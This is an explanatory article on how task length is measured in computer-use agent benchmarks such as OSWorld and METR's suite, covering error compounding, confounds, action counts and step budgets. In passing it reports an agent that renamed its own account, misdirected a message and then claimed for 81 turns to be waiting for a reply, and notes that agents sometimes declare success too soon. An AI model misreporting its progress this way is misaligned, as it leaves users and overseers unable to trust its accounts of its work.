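# Measuring task length in computer-use evaluations, and what else the measures pick up

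## What makes a computer task long?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or code actions. A user types an instruction in plain language, such as "add page numbers to this document", and the agent works through the same windows and menus that a person would. To evaluate these agents, researchers give them a fixed set of tasks and count how many they finish. Researchers often report that success falls as tasks get longer.

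The definition of a long task varies between evaluations. A task may count as long because a person needs many clicks and keystrokes or many minutes to complete it, or because it involves several applications or files. These measures do not always agree, and each tends to rise with other things that make a task hard. A lower success rate on longer tasks therefore does not by itself establish that length causes the agent to fail.

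### The agent loop

A computer-use agent consists of a large language model, usually one that accepts images, and a program that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model the instruction and a view of the machine, usually a screenshot. Some agents use an accessibility tree instead of the screenshot or alongside it. This tree is a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, with their names, positions and sizes. The model returns an action, such as a left click at a certain pixel or the key combination Ctrl+C. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and calls the model again. One turn of this loop is a step. A step can hold several actions, because many agents write their actions as short Python scripts, and a script can click or type many times before the program calls the model again.

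At each step, an agent must decide what to do and then ground that decision, which means finding the right element on the screen and acting on it at the right place. An agent may correctly choose to open a menu and then click just beside it. Some systems use a different model for each job. Agent S2 is one of two agents whose running time Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang studied in *OSWORLD-HUMAN* (2026). It uses a large model to write the plan for the step in words and a much smaller vision model to turn the words into screen coordinates.

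The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches the step budget, the maximum number of steps the evaluation allows.

### OSWorld and its scores

Much of the evidence on task length comes from OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *OSWORLD* (2024). It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, which the researchers took from forums and tutorials or made up themselves. The software is mostly free and familiar: the Chrome browser, LibreOffice's spreadsheet, document and slide programs, a mail program, a media player, a code editor and the image editor GIMP. In 268 tasks the agent uses one application, and in 101 it uses several. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, for example because the software lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes these by declaring them impossible.

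Each task starts from a prepared virtual machine, often with a file already open, and ends with a script that checks the machine's final state. If the instruction was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether the cookies are gone, but not how the agent deleted them. This is fair to agents that find an unexpected route, but a failed run scores zero with no explanation. Dong (2026) points out in *OSWorld-Pro* that a keyboard error needs a different fix from a misplaced click. *OSWorld-Pro* divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals so that a developer can see how far an agent got. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% there, against 83.4% on OSWorld.

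Benchmarks also mark some successful runs as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Qian audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the scoring had rejected a valid result. If such errors are more common on tasks with more parts to check, they explain some of the apparent drop in success on longer tasks.

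In 2024, the best agent, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36%. Agents have since scored higher than the students did, but on a revised version of the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes repairs to some 300 reported faults. On 7 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also act by writing code, at 90.2%. Alibaba reports 86.1% for its Qwen3.8-Max, according to Steel.dev's list.

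The tasks changed, so the 2024 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed OSWorld when the top score was near 70% and still attributed much of the rise to better agents. It also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. If that share hasn't changed, the best systems have little left to gain on OSWorld.

The step budget also affects scores. Xie and colleagues stopped every run at 15 steps, whereas the leading entries on the current leaderboard had 100. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A tight budget makes long tasks fail because the evaluation cuts them off, but extra steps also help on short tasks by leaving room for a second try. Epoch AI reports that only about 12% of OSWorld's tasks take a person more than 20 actions, so Claude's gain of 20 points probably did not come from long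 tasks alone. More steps do not always help, however. The open model OpenCUA-72B scores 39.0% with 15 steps, 44.9% with 50 and 45.0% with 100.

### Two tasks side by side

Two of the OSWorld tasks that Epoch AI describes differ greatly in length. In one, the user wants the background layer of an image open in GIMP filled with green and the object layer left unchanged. A person can do this in 6 actions, counting clicks, text entries and key commands, and 6 is also the median for the whole benchmark. In the other, the agent helps a user grade multiple-choice English exams by comparing the remaining students' answers with the answer key and recording the detailed scores in a spreadsheet that is already open. This takes 104 actions. Both counts come from the reference solutions that Abhyankar and colleagues wrote for every OSWorld task.

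The exam task is about seventeen times as long as the GIMP task by action count. The GIMP task needs one application and one image, while the exam task needs the spreadsheet, the answer key and the students' papers, and perhaps a second application to read them in. Epoch AI doesn't report how long either task takes a human, but the median across all of OSWorld was just under two minutes.

The gap is probably smaller when measured in time. Grading is repetitive, so someone who has entered one student's marks can enter the next student's without much thought. Someone who has never opened GIMP has to find out what a layer is, how to select the right one and which command fills it, so the six actions could take several minutes. Epoch AI expects that many of OSWorld's longest human times come from people learning unfamiliar software, such as GIMP.

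The order could even reverse for an agent. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts in about 30% of OSWorld's tasks, particularly those involving spreadsheets. If a script can read the exam papers, an agent might enter all the marks in a step or two, fewer than it would take if it got lost in GIMP's menus.

The measures diverge more clearly in other OSWorld tasks. One task is to record processor activity over 30 seconds. Xie and colleagues list it among the tasks that agents find easier than people do. It can be done with a single command, but it takes at least 30 seconds. Another task is to copy one spreadsheet cell and search for its contents in Chrome. This involves two applications, while the GIMP task involves one, but it requires little more than copying, switching windows, pasting and pressing Enter.

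### Required and realised length

All of these measures try to capture required length, the work that a task needs from any competent solver. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly defines a task's "horizon" as the number of decisions, actions or interactions between the starting state and completion, and treats it as a property of the task rather than of the system attempting it. Realised length, by contrast, is the number of steps, or the time, that a particular agent spent on a particular run. If an agent retries a short task fifty times, the realised length grows but the required length stays the same.

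A task's required length often differs from its realised length. When Xie and colleagues told an agent to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP, which takes a few actions, it tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty. It also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague over the company chat where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. In 98 actions over 22 minutes, it made only two changes to its environment, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message.

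Ordinary runs wander as well. Even the best agents that Abhyankar and colleagues evaluated took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary.

A plot of success against the number of steps an agent took can slope downwards even if required length has no effect, because runs that are going wrong tend to drag on. Comparing several agents on the same tasks shows the problem, because the required length is then the same for all of them. For the OpenComputer benchmark, Wizwand's *Computer Use on OpenComputer* lists GPT-5.4 with an average of 19.0 steps and 68.3% success, and the small model GUI-OWL-1.5-8B with 73.6 steps and 5.7%. The relation between steps and success is loose, though. Gemini-3-Flash took fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (25.4 against 31.5) but succeeded far less often (16.4% against 64.4%). An agent can also fail quickly, by giving up or by declaring success too soon.

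Clock time also depends on the agent's speed. Agent S2 and a rival, GTA1, both created a user account with access to a single folder, in 50 and 54 steps respectively. S2 took over 40 minutes and GTA1 almost twice as long, mainly because GTA1 drafts several candidate actions at every step and then has a second model choose among them. Newer models differ by a similar factor. On OSWorld 2.0, a successor that Epoch AI describes as 108 long-horizon tasks, OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and about 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher.

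### What else rises with length

Even if researchers could measure required length perfectly, they would still face confounds, meaning things that change along with length and could themselves cause the change in success. One is local difficulty, which is how likely a given agent is to fail one stage of a task when it starts that stage from a correct state. Long tasks may contain harder stages. Another is domain familiarity, which is how well the agent or the person already knows the software and the kind of work. An obscure program can make a task both slow for people and error-prone for agents. A third is grounding, which is finding and hitting the right controls on the screen. A longer task may lead through more crowded screens with smaller controls.

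It is easy to treat a task's length and its difficulty as the same thing. Xie and colleagues, for example, sorted OSWorld's tasks by how long people took to do them and labelled the groups easy, medium and hard.

A developer who assumes that an agent fails on long tasks because of their length may fix the wrong thing. If length is why an agent keeps failing on long spreadsheet tasks, it makes sense to give it a better record of what it has already done, more checks along the way and a way to return to an earlier state. If the agent is missing the cells it tries to click, those remedies will do little, and it needs training in grounding. The cause is not always obvious from the log of a run. Abhyankar and colleagues traced 23% of GTA1's errors to poor grounding, which added as many as 30 steps to a single task, and a run with 30 extra steps looks much like trouble with a long task.

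The main causes of failure also differ between agents. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures by agents built on GPT-4V. Among the genuine failures in Qian's 2026 audit, poor planning and poor checking of results were more common than errors of execution and grounding. The two samples cover different tasks, so the comparison doesn't establish a clear trend. Still, a team that used the 2024 figure to set its priorities may well have been working on the smaller problem in 2026.

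## What would results look like if only length mattered?

Even if every step were equally easy, agents would finish a smaller share of long tasks than short ones, because they would have more chances to go wrong. A simple calculation gives the size of this effect and can serve as a null model, a baseline for the results to expect when only the number of steps changes.

### The null model

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. To complete an n-step task, it must get all n steps right, which happens with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, it finishes 60% of 10-step tasks and 13% of 40-step tasks. The steps in the longer tasks are no harder, so success falls only because more of them have to go right, an effect called error compounding.

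The formula assumes that the task needs every step, that p is the same throughout, that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate that a task can be about ln(s)/ln(p) steps long before the success rate drops below a chosen level s. For a success rate of 50%, that gives 14 steps at p = 0.95 and 69 steps at p = 0.99, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer task. They offer this only as an illustration. In their own experiments, accuracy per step fell as the run went on.

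Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. The research organisation METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a person. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail.

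However, a good fit is weak evidence for that mechanism. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to a set of mathematical programming problems, and real models' results come close to it, even though solving these problems often depends on finding one correct mathematical reduction rather than completing a long derivation without errors.

### The same figures from one hard step

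The figures of 60% and 13% can arise without any compounding. Suppose the agent never fails an ordinary step, but some tasks contain one hard step, which it passes only 5% of the time. If 42% of the 10-step tasks contain a hard step, the agent fails 40% of the short tasks and finishes 60%. If 92% of the 40-step tasks contain one, the agent fails 87% of the long tasks and finishes 13%.

Nobody could tell these two situations apart from the falling success rate alone. Running each task twice would help, as long as the runs are independent:

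| | 10 steps: one run succeeds | 10 steps: both of two runs succeed | 40 steps: one run succeeds | 40 steps: both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes every step 95% of the time | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| Some tasks contain one hard step | 60% | 58% | 13% | 8% |

If the risk of failure is spread evenly across steps, the agent could pass or fail any short task on any run, but if the risk is concentrated in one step, the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

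The difference matters to developers. If every step carries a 5% risk of failure, general improvements in reliability will help, and so will retrying failed steps. But if one kind of step causes all the failures, improving the other steps won't help. The difference also matters for forecasts. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same ambiguity in METR's results. If agents fail on long tasks because they cannot find the difficult path to the solution, smarter systems should eventually manage tasks of any length. But if they fail because they occasionally make a mistake they can't recover from, there will always be some length at which they usually fail.

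Both patterns occur in real models. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave language models two puzzles with their winning strategies and had them work out each move in a separate call. In Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs between pegs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap sides, it made almost no errors on most steps but failed a few of them more than half the time. A majority vote over repeated answers works when errors are rare and scattered, as in Tower of Hanoi. It didn't fix the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Different models struggled with largely different steps, so the difficulty didn't come only from the puzzle itself.

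### Three effects of longer tasks

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects that can lower success on longer tasks and proposes a control for each.

| Effect | What changes in longer tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Error compounding | The stages are no harder, but more of them must succeed | Measure success on each stage separately and multiply the results |
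| Harder local work | The stages themselves are harder, for example more ambiguous or more specialised | Match the difficulty of the stages in short and long tasks |
| History dependence | Later stages become harder because of what the agent has already done, seen or got wrong | Compare runs that keep their history with runs that start from a reset, compressed or repaired one |

All three could affect the 104-action exam task from OSWorld. Entering one student's marks may be easy, but the agent has to get every student's right, so the chance of an error compounds. The local work may also be harder at some steps, for example if one answer sheet is harder to read than the rest. History dependence could matter too. If the agent skips a row early on and enters each later set of marks in the row below the last one, it will put them in the wrong rows even if it reads the papers correctly.

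In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent succeeds at each of four code repairs 80% of the time. It should complete all four about 41% of the time if nothing about the longer job makes the repairs harder. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides length is probably lowering its success rate. Peng and colleagues measure this gap with the horizon residual, the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and actual rates, which doesn't identify the cause.

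An agent's earlier work can have a large effect on its later success. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each fix started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

### When more steps make a hard step more likely

Compounding is hard to separate clearly from harder local work, because a task with more steps is more likely to contain a very hard one. If the agent fails at that step, the failure could be attributed to either length or difficulty.

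Suppose that hard steps occur at random in both short and long tasks, at a rate of one in 19. As before, the agent passes 5% of hard steps and all ordinary ones. About 42% of 10-step tasks and 88% of 40-step tasks then contain at least one hard step. The agent passes 95% of steps on average, and it completes 60% of the short tasks and 13% of the long ones, exactly as in the null model. The earlier example, in which 92% of the long tasks contained a hard step, is therefore close to what chance would produce.

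In this case it is reasonable to call the decline across the whole set of tasks an effect of length, because the long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard steps as the short ones, only more of them. But a hard step causes each individual failure, and the agent would have finished the 40-step task if its hard steps had been removed. A developer should therefore still work on the hard steps.

Long tasks involve harder local work than short ones when a larger share of their steps are hard. If one step in 10 were hard in the 40-step tasks, the success rate on those tasks would be about 2%. Length would explain the drop from 60% to 13%, and harder steps would explain the further drop to 2%.

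*A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* offers one explanation of METR's results, which assumes that the share of hard steps stays roughly constant, so that tasks of similar length have similar numbers of tricky subtasks. That is plausible for tasks built from similar parts, but METR's suite avoids long tasks that are just several short tasks in a row, according to *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a forum post whose author has worked with METR. The suite's longer tasks therefore tend to need more judgement and more specialised knowledge, although the author doubts that missing knowledge explains much of the failure on them.

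Length and difficulty also rise together in computer use. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76.3% of the tasks that people expected to be hard were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of those that people expected to be easy. Agents averaged between 301 and 450 steps on 42.9% of the tasks in the hard group and 18.9% of those in the easy group. These are the steps agents actually took, so the longer runs partly reflect agents getting stuck. The figures can't show how much more work the hard tasks required, or whether the extra work caused the failures.

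### What it would take to isolate length

To isolate length, an experiment has to vary the number of steps a task requires while keeping step difficulty, software, interface, budget and scoring the same, and each of these conditions is harder to meet than it sounds.

The steps need to be equally difficult for the agent under test, so human ratings are not enough. Peng and colleagues point out that difficulty also depends on the information and tools available. The same code change may be easy when a failing test points to the fault, and hard when the agent gets no feedback until the end. In computer use, the extra steps should be in the same programs, on screens no more crowded and with controls no harder to hit.

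An evaluation can keep the step budget fixed in total or per stage. With a total limit of 100 steps, an agent has room for ten attempts at a 10-step task but only two and a half at a 40-step task. If the limit instead rises in proportion to length, the agent gets 400 steps for the longer task and can spend most of them on one difficult stage. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting both comparisons where possible.

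The scoring method alone can create or remove a decline in scores as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each step it attempts and can carry on after a failure. Binary completion, which gives credit only if every check passes, produces average scores of 60% on 10-step tasks and 13% on 40-step tasks. A partial score based on the share of steps passed averages 95% at both lengths. If the first failure ends the run, the same partial score averages 76% on 10-step tasks and 41% on 40-step tasks.

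Adding steps can also add a different kind of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthen some tasks by joining several independent ones. Even then, they allow for extra actions to switch between goals and check that one job has not disturbed another. An experimenter would need to keep these additions small or measure their difficulty separately.

A longer run also produces more history, however the experimenter designs the tasks. An experiment that met all these conditions would therefore still measure error compounding and history dependence together. To separate them, the experimenter would have to reset or repair the history as well.

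### When the assumptions fail

Real agents often do better than pⁿ predicts because they break its assumptions, most obviously by recovering from mistakes. If an agent with p = 0.95 immediately notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 97.5%, and it completes 78% of 10-step tasks and 36% of 40-step tasks. The curve keeps the same shape, so someone who fitted it would overestimate how often the agent gets a step right the first time. If the agent instead reviews its work at the end and rescues half of the failed runs, success declines much more gently, from 80% on 10-step tasks to 56% on 40-step tasks. Both kinds of recovery take extra steps, so a tight budget can prevent them.

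*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them older, on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps. Recovery was rare, and a pⁿ-type curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of failure, but it may partly reflect earlier mistakes carrying forward. An agent that has got an account balance wrong can go on reporting wrong balances without making a new error. Either way, a good fit to pⁿ did not mean that accuracy stayed constant during a run.

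Failed steps can also cluster. An agent might misread the instruction in 5% of its runs and get every step wrong in those runs, but make no mistakes in the rest. Any given step would still succeed 95% of the time, and the agent would complete 95% of tasks at every length, because the failed steps would all fall in the same runs.

Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve in a similar way. If the agent passes 99% of steps in half of the tasks and 91% in the other half, the average is 95%. Overall success is then 65% at 10 steps and 35% at 40, compared with 60% and 13% if the agent passed 95% of steps in every task. At 40 steps, nearly all the successes come from the easier half. Peng and colleagues therefore advise multiplying the stage results within each task before averaging across tasks. The order can make a large difference. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and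 projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. The higher figure probably comes from averaging separate curves for different models and tasks.

This flattening complicated the debate about METR's data. Ord had warned in a footnote that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates would look like a single failure rate that falls over time. Ord nevertheless dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A more flexible curve fitted to METR's data had shown a declining rate for every model, and Ord found that consistency convincing.

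Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve can't support this conclusion. If tasks may differ in difficulty, a curve that appears to show a falling risk of failure is equally compatible with a risk that stays constant or rises within each task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant risk but varied the risk between tasks, and the flexible curve still showed a clear decline. Repeated runs provide more information, and in METR's data they gave no evidence of a declining risk. For five leading models in an older release of the data, they suggested a rising risk, but that result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. The result could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao concludes that settling the question would require observing the same task at several lengths.

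There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in ways that human time does not capture. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how often an AI's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. If human time determined the chance of success and the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%.

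OSWorld shows a similar pattern. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 repeatedly on the same tasks. It succeeded in 57.6% of runs. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have passed all three of three runs on about 19% of tasks, but it did so on 45.4%. Over ten runs, it solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time.

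Some of this spread must come from length, because OSWorld's tasks range from a few actions to more than a hundred. But length alone does not easily explain it. Half of the tasks take a person six actions or more, so an agent that passed 36% of all tasks on all ten attempts would need to succeed at least about 95% of the time on each action. At that rate, it would fail a 20-action task on all ten attempts only about 1% of the time. Only about 12% of the tasks are longer than that, yet the agent never solved about 22%. Faulty tasks could account for much of the gap, since Epoch AI judged that about 10% had serious errors.

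Unclear instructions also lower success rates. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state exactly what the checking script checked for, the agent's success in single runs rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, although the tasks were no shorter.

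## How are the actions in a task counted?

To find out whether length lowers success, researchers need to know, before any agent attempts a task, how much work it requires. OSWorld-Human, by Abhyankar and colleagues, provides reference solutions for OSWorld tasks. The number of actions in a task's reference solution is its human action count.

### Writing the reference solutions

Two computer science graduate students worked out the solutions. Most OSWorld tasks come with a source, such as a forum thread where someone explained how to do the task. The students translated the explanation into the actions that OSWorld allows, leaving out exact screen coordinates because these can differ between machines. If a task had no source, or the source was ambiguous, they worked out the steps themselves and compared the result with the benchmark's own answer, which for LibreOffice tasks is a finished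 file.

The two students then checked each other's solutions and settled any differences. They carried out the final actions by hand in OSWorld's virtual machine and confirmed that the checking script passed the result. The listed actions are therefore enough to complete the task, but some may be unnecessary.

The students also had to decide what a typical user would do. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly excluded scripts. For example, they didn't use LibreOffice's scripting language to edit a spreadsheet unless the source used it. They did accept commands and scripts in the group of tasks about the operating system itself.

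### Single and grouped actions

Each task has two counts. In the single-action count, every click, text entry or key command counts as one. In the grouped-action count, consecutive actions count as one if a person could do them all correctly from the same screenshot. Clicking a text field, typing in it and pressing Enter counts as three single actions but one grouped action. If a click opens a new window, the next action starts a new group, because the earlier screenshot doesn't show the new window's contents. The grouped count estimates how many times an efficient agent would have to call its model.

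Grouping can greatly shorten a task. One example in Abhyankar and colleagues' conference slides goes from 11 steps to 2. In the published version of OSWorld-Human, tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc average 13.2 single actions or 4.5 groups, while tasks in the image editor GIMP average 2.8 single actions or 2.0 groups. The spreadsheet tasks are nearly five times as long as the image-editing tasks when measured in single actions, but only a little over twice as long when measured in groups. Spreadsheet actions are easy to group because the cells usually stay in view.

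Two programs can swap places in task length depending on whether the count is of single actions or groups of actions. In an earlier draft, Calc tasks averaged 13.6 single actions and tasks in the mail program Thunderbird averaged 9.6, but Thunderbird tasks had more groups, 8.8 against 5.9. A researcher comparing short tasks with long ones would therefore have had to choose a unit first.

The draft also gave higher figures for GIMP: 4.6 single actions and 3.2 groups. Both versions cover 369 OSWorld tasks, so the 40% drop in GIMP's single-action average probably comes mostly from a change in how the team counted. Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions, so an error of two matters much more than it would for a task that needs 100.

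### Few of the tasks are long

Epoch AI reports that OSWorld's tasks need a median of 6 actions, with about 12% needing more than 20 and only 5% needing more than 50. It leaves out eight tasks that involve Google Drive. Of the remaining 361, about 43 need more than 20 actions and about 18 need more than 50.

Eighteen tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each one could easily pass as few as 5 or as many as 13. The long tasks also differ in kind from the rest, because spreadsheet tasks and tasks that use several applications tend to need more actions. An agent that does badly on tasks with more than 20 actions may be having trouble with spreadsheets or with moving between programs.

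Epoch AI doesn't expect task length to explain much of the difference between models' OSWorld scores, because few tasks are long. That is reasonable for overall scores, but length could still greatly affect scores on the few long tasks.

### What the count depends on

The count depends first on which actions are allowed. One OSWorld task is to fill every blank cell in a block of 30 rows and 4 columns with the value from the cell above. If 40 separate cells are blank, a person needs 80 actions to select each one together with the cell above it and press the fill-down shortcut. A short Python script can fill them all in a single step. Another task, installing an extension in a code editor from a file, takes several clicks through the menus or one typed command. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, the window for typing commands. Whether an agent may use code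 affects its chance of success as well as the number of actions it takes.

The students accepted commands for operating-system tasks but mostly excluded them elsewhere, so the averages for different programs don't all follow the same rule. The draft's average of 4.9 actions for operating-system tasks might have been considerably higher if the students had used only menus.

The count also depends on which solution is counted. People who answer questions on forums usually want to give instructions that work and are easy to follow, which may not be the shortest. Abhyankar and colleagues describe their solutions as the minimal steps that a human would perceive, and they note that an agent could finish a task in fewer. The action count is therefore an upper limit on the fewest actions a task needs. It may exceed that minimum by more for unfamiliar software, where annotators are less likely to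 know the shortcuts. If so, some of the apparent extra length of those tasks would come from the annotators' lack of domain familiarity.

Typing a digit and typing a paragraph both count as one text entry. Reading adds no actions unless the person has to scroll or open something. In the exam-grading task, comparing a student's answers with the key adds no actions, although a mistake there would make the result wrong, as would a mistake in typing the mark.

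Finally, clicking an obvious OK button counts as much as choosing the right command from an obscure menu. Results from human testers show that the number of actions can be a poor guide to difficulty. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested people on 226 tasks in imitations of business software and in simpler exercises with forms, menus and date pickers. None of the testers had used the applications before.

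| Tasks | Average human steps | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| Input forms | 11.3 | 90% |
| Imitation of Workday (staff records and leave) | 14.3 | 62.5% |
| Imitation of SAP (stock control) | 33.6 | 50% |
| Imitation of Salesforce (customer records) | 55.5 | 62.5% |

The Workday tasks took only three more steps than the forms, yet success was 27.5 percentage points lower. The Salesforce tasks took almost four times as many steps as the Workday tasks, but success did not drop further. Each of the three business applications has only eight tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on complex tasks partly to unfamiliar software and complicated instructions, and partly to long sequences in which one mistake ruins the result.

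### The fewest possible actions

An action count depends on the annotators' choice of route unless it is a true minimum. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy needs to complete it. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the solver has seen so far.

Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers can establish the minimum number of actions from an expert's demonstration, a formal specification of the task or an oracle solver (a program that reliably finds the best solution). A demonstration alone can't prove a minimum. If an expert finishes in 8 actions, someone still has to rule out every sequence of 7. With only 50 possible actions on each screen, there would be about 780 billion such sequences. Real screens allow many more actions, because an agent can click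 anywhere and type anything.

Some puzzles have a known minimum number of moves. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving a stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. There is no such formula for tasks in office software, and finding the minimum would require a precise model of how every command changes the file.

A plausible solution can easily include more actions than the task needs, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. They give an intrinsic horizon of 8 to the task of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. The third action in their solution sorts the results by rating, but the instruction doesn't ask for highly rated headphones, so an optimal solver could skip that action and finish in 7.

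The minimum number of actions also depends on what the solver already knows. On one of OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks, a solver that knew the answer in advance could declare the task impossible without first looking through the menus to find out. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* is to submit an expense claim using employee details from an earlier report. A solver that already knew the details could type them in without opening the report.

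For a fair comparison with agents, the ideal solver should know the software perfectly but have to look up anything specific to the task. Even then, the number of actions would depend partly on luck, since the missing detail might be in the first email it opens or the tenth. The intrinsic horizon would have to be the average or the maximum over such cases, rather than the length of one ideal run. Wang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty in their own experiments because they lengthen tasks on purpose, so they only need to know that each addition raises the minimum number of actions.

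### Why the agent's own steps are a worse measure

Every evaluation already records how many steps the agent took, so this number is much easier to get than a reference solution. But it measures realised length, which includes the agent's mistakes and its attempts to correct them.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, by Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and colleagues, annotators went through recorded runs step by step and noted which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

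| Outcome of the subgoal | Average steps spent on it |
|---|---|
| Completed | 6.2 |
| Possible, but the agent made no progress | 10.5 |
| Possible, and the agent made progress but didn't complete it | 18.7 |
| Impossible in that environment | 18.8 |

Agents spent three times as many steps on subgoals they advanced but didn't complete as on those they completed. Some of the unfinished subgoals may have needed more work, but that can't explain the steps spent on impossible ones. Only 2% of subgoals were impossible, but they show that failure by itself can make a run long.

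How many more steps an agent takes when it fails varies by agent. In a separate comparison of 14 models, in which another model judged the steps, every model took more steps on the possible subgoals it failed than on those it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 8.2 steps on failed subgoals and 4.9 on completed ones, while Qwen 3.5 122B averaged 62.8 and 6.4. On impossible subgoals, Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5 steps and MiniMax M3 averaged 80.7. A graph of success against steps would therefore slope downward differently for each model, partly because some models give up sooner than others.

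Agents often spend the extra steps repeating themselves. Abhyankar and colleagues found that when tasks failed after 50 or more steps, 66% of the steps were part of loops. In a typical loop, the agent clicks the wrong place, notices that the folder hasn't opened, and clicks the wrong place again. In one run, an agent spent 100 steps trying and failing to make one click, which would make the task one of the longest in OSWorld by step count.

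Successful runs can also contain a lot of wasted work. Zhilin Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A low step count doesn't mean that a task was short or that the agent was efficient. Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 31.5 steps per task, the fewest of the 14 models, but completed only 10.2% of the tasks.

### Comparing agents' steps with people's

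Dividing an agent's step count by a human's gives a rough measure of how much extra work the agent does. In *UI-CUBE*, agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, where people averaged 5.6 steps, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex tasks, where people averaged 41.4.

The lower ratio does not show that agents become more efficient on longer tasks. The human figures come from people who were new to the software, so those figures include wrong turns, probably more of them on the complex tasks. Cristescu and colleagues describe the ratio in terms of the steps required to complete a task. If it covers only successful runs, the agents' figures for complex tasks come from the 9% to 19% of those tasks that they finished, which were probably the easier ones. If it includes failed runs, agents that gave up early would have lowered the ratio.

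OSWorld-Human compares agents with carefully prepared solutions and reports that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. However, Abhyankar and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing an agent's success rate by an efficiency score, rather than by comparing step counts directly.

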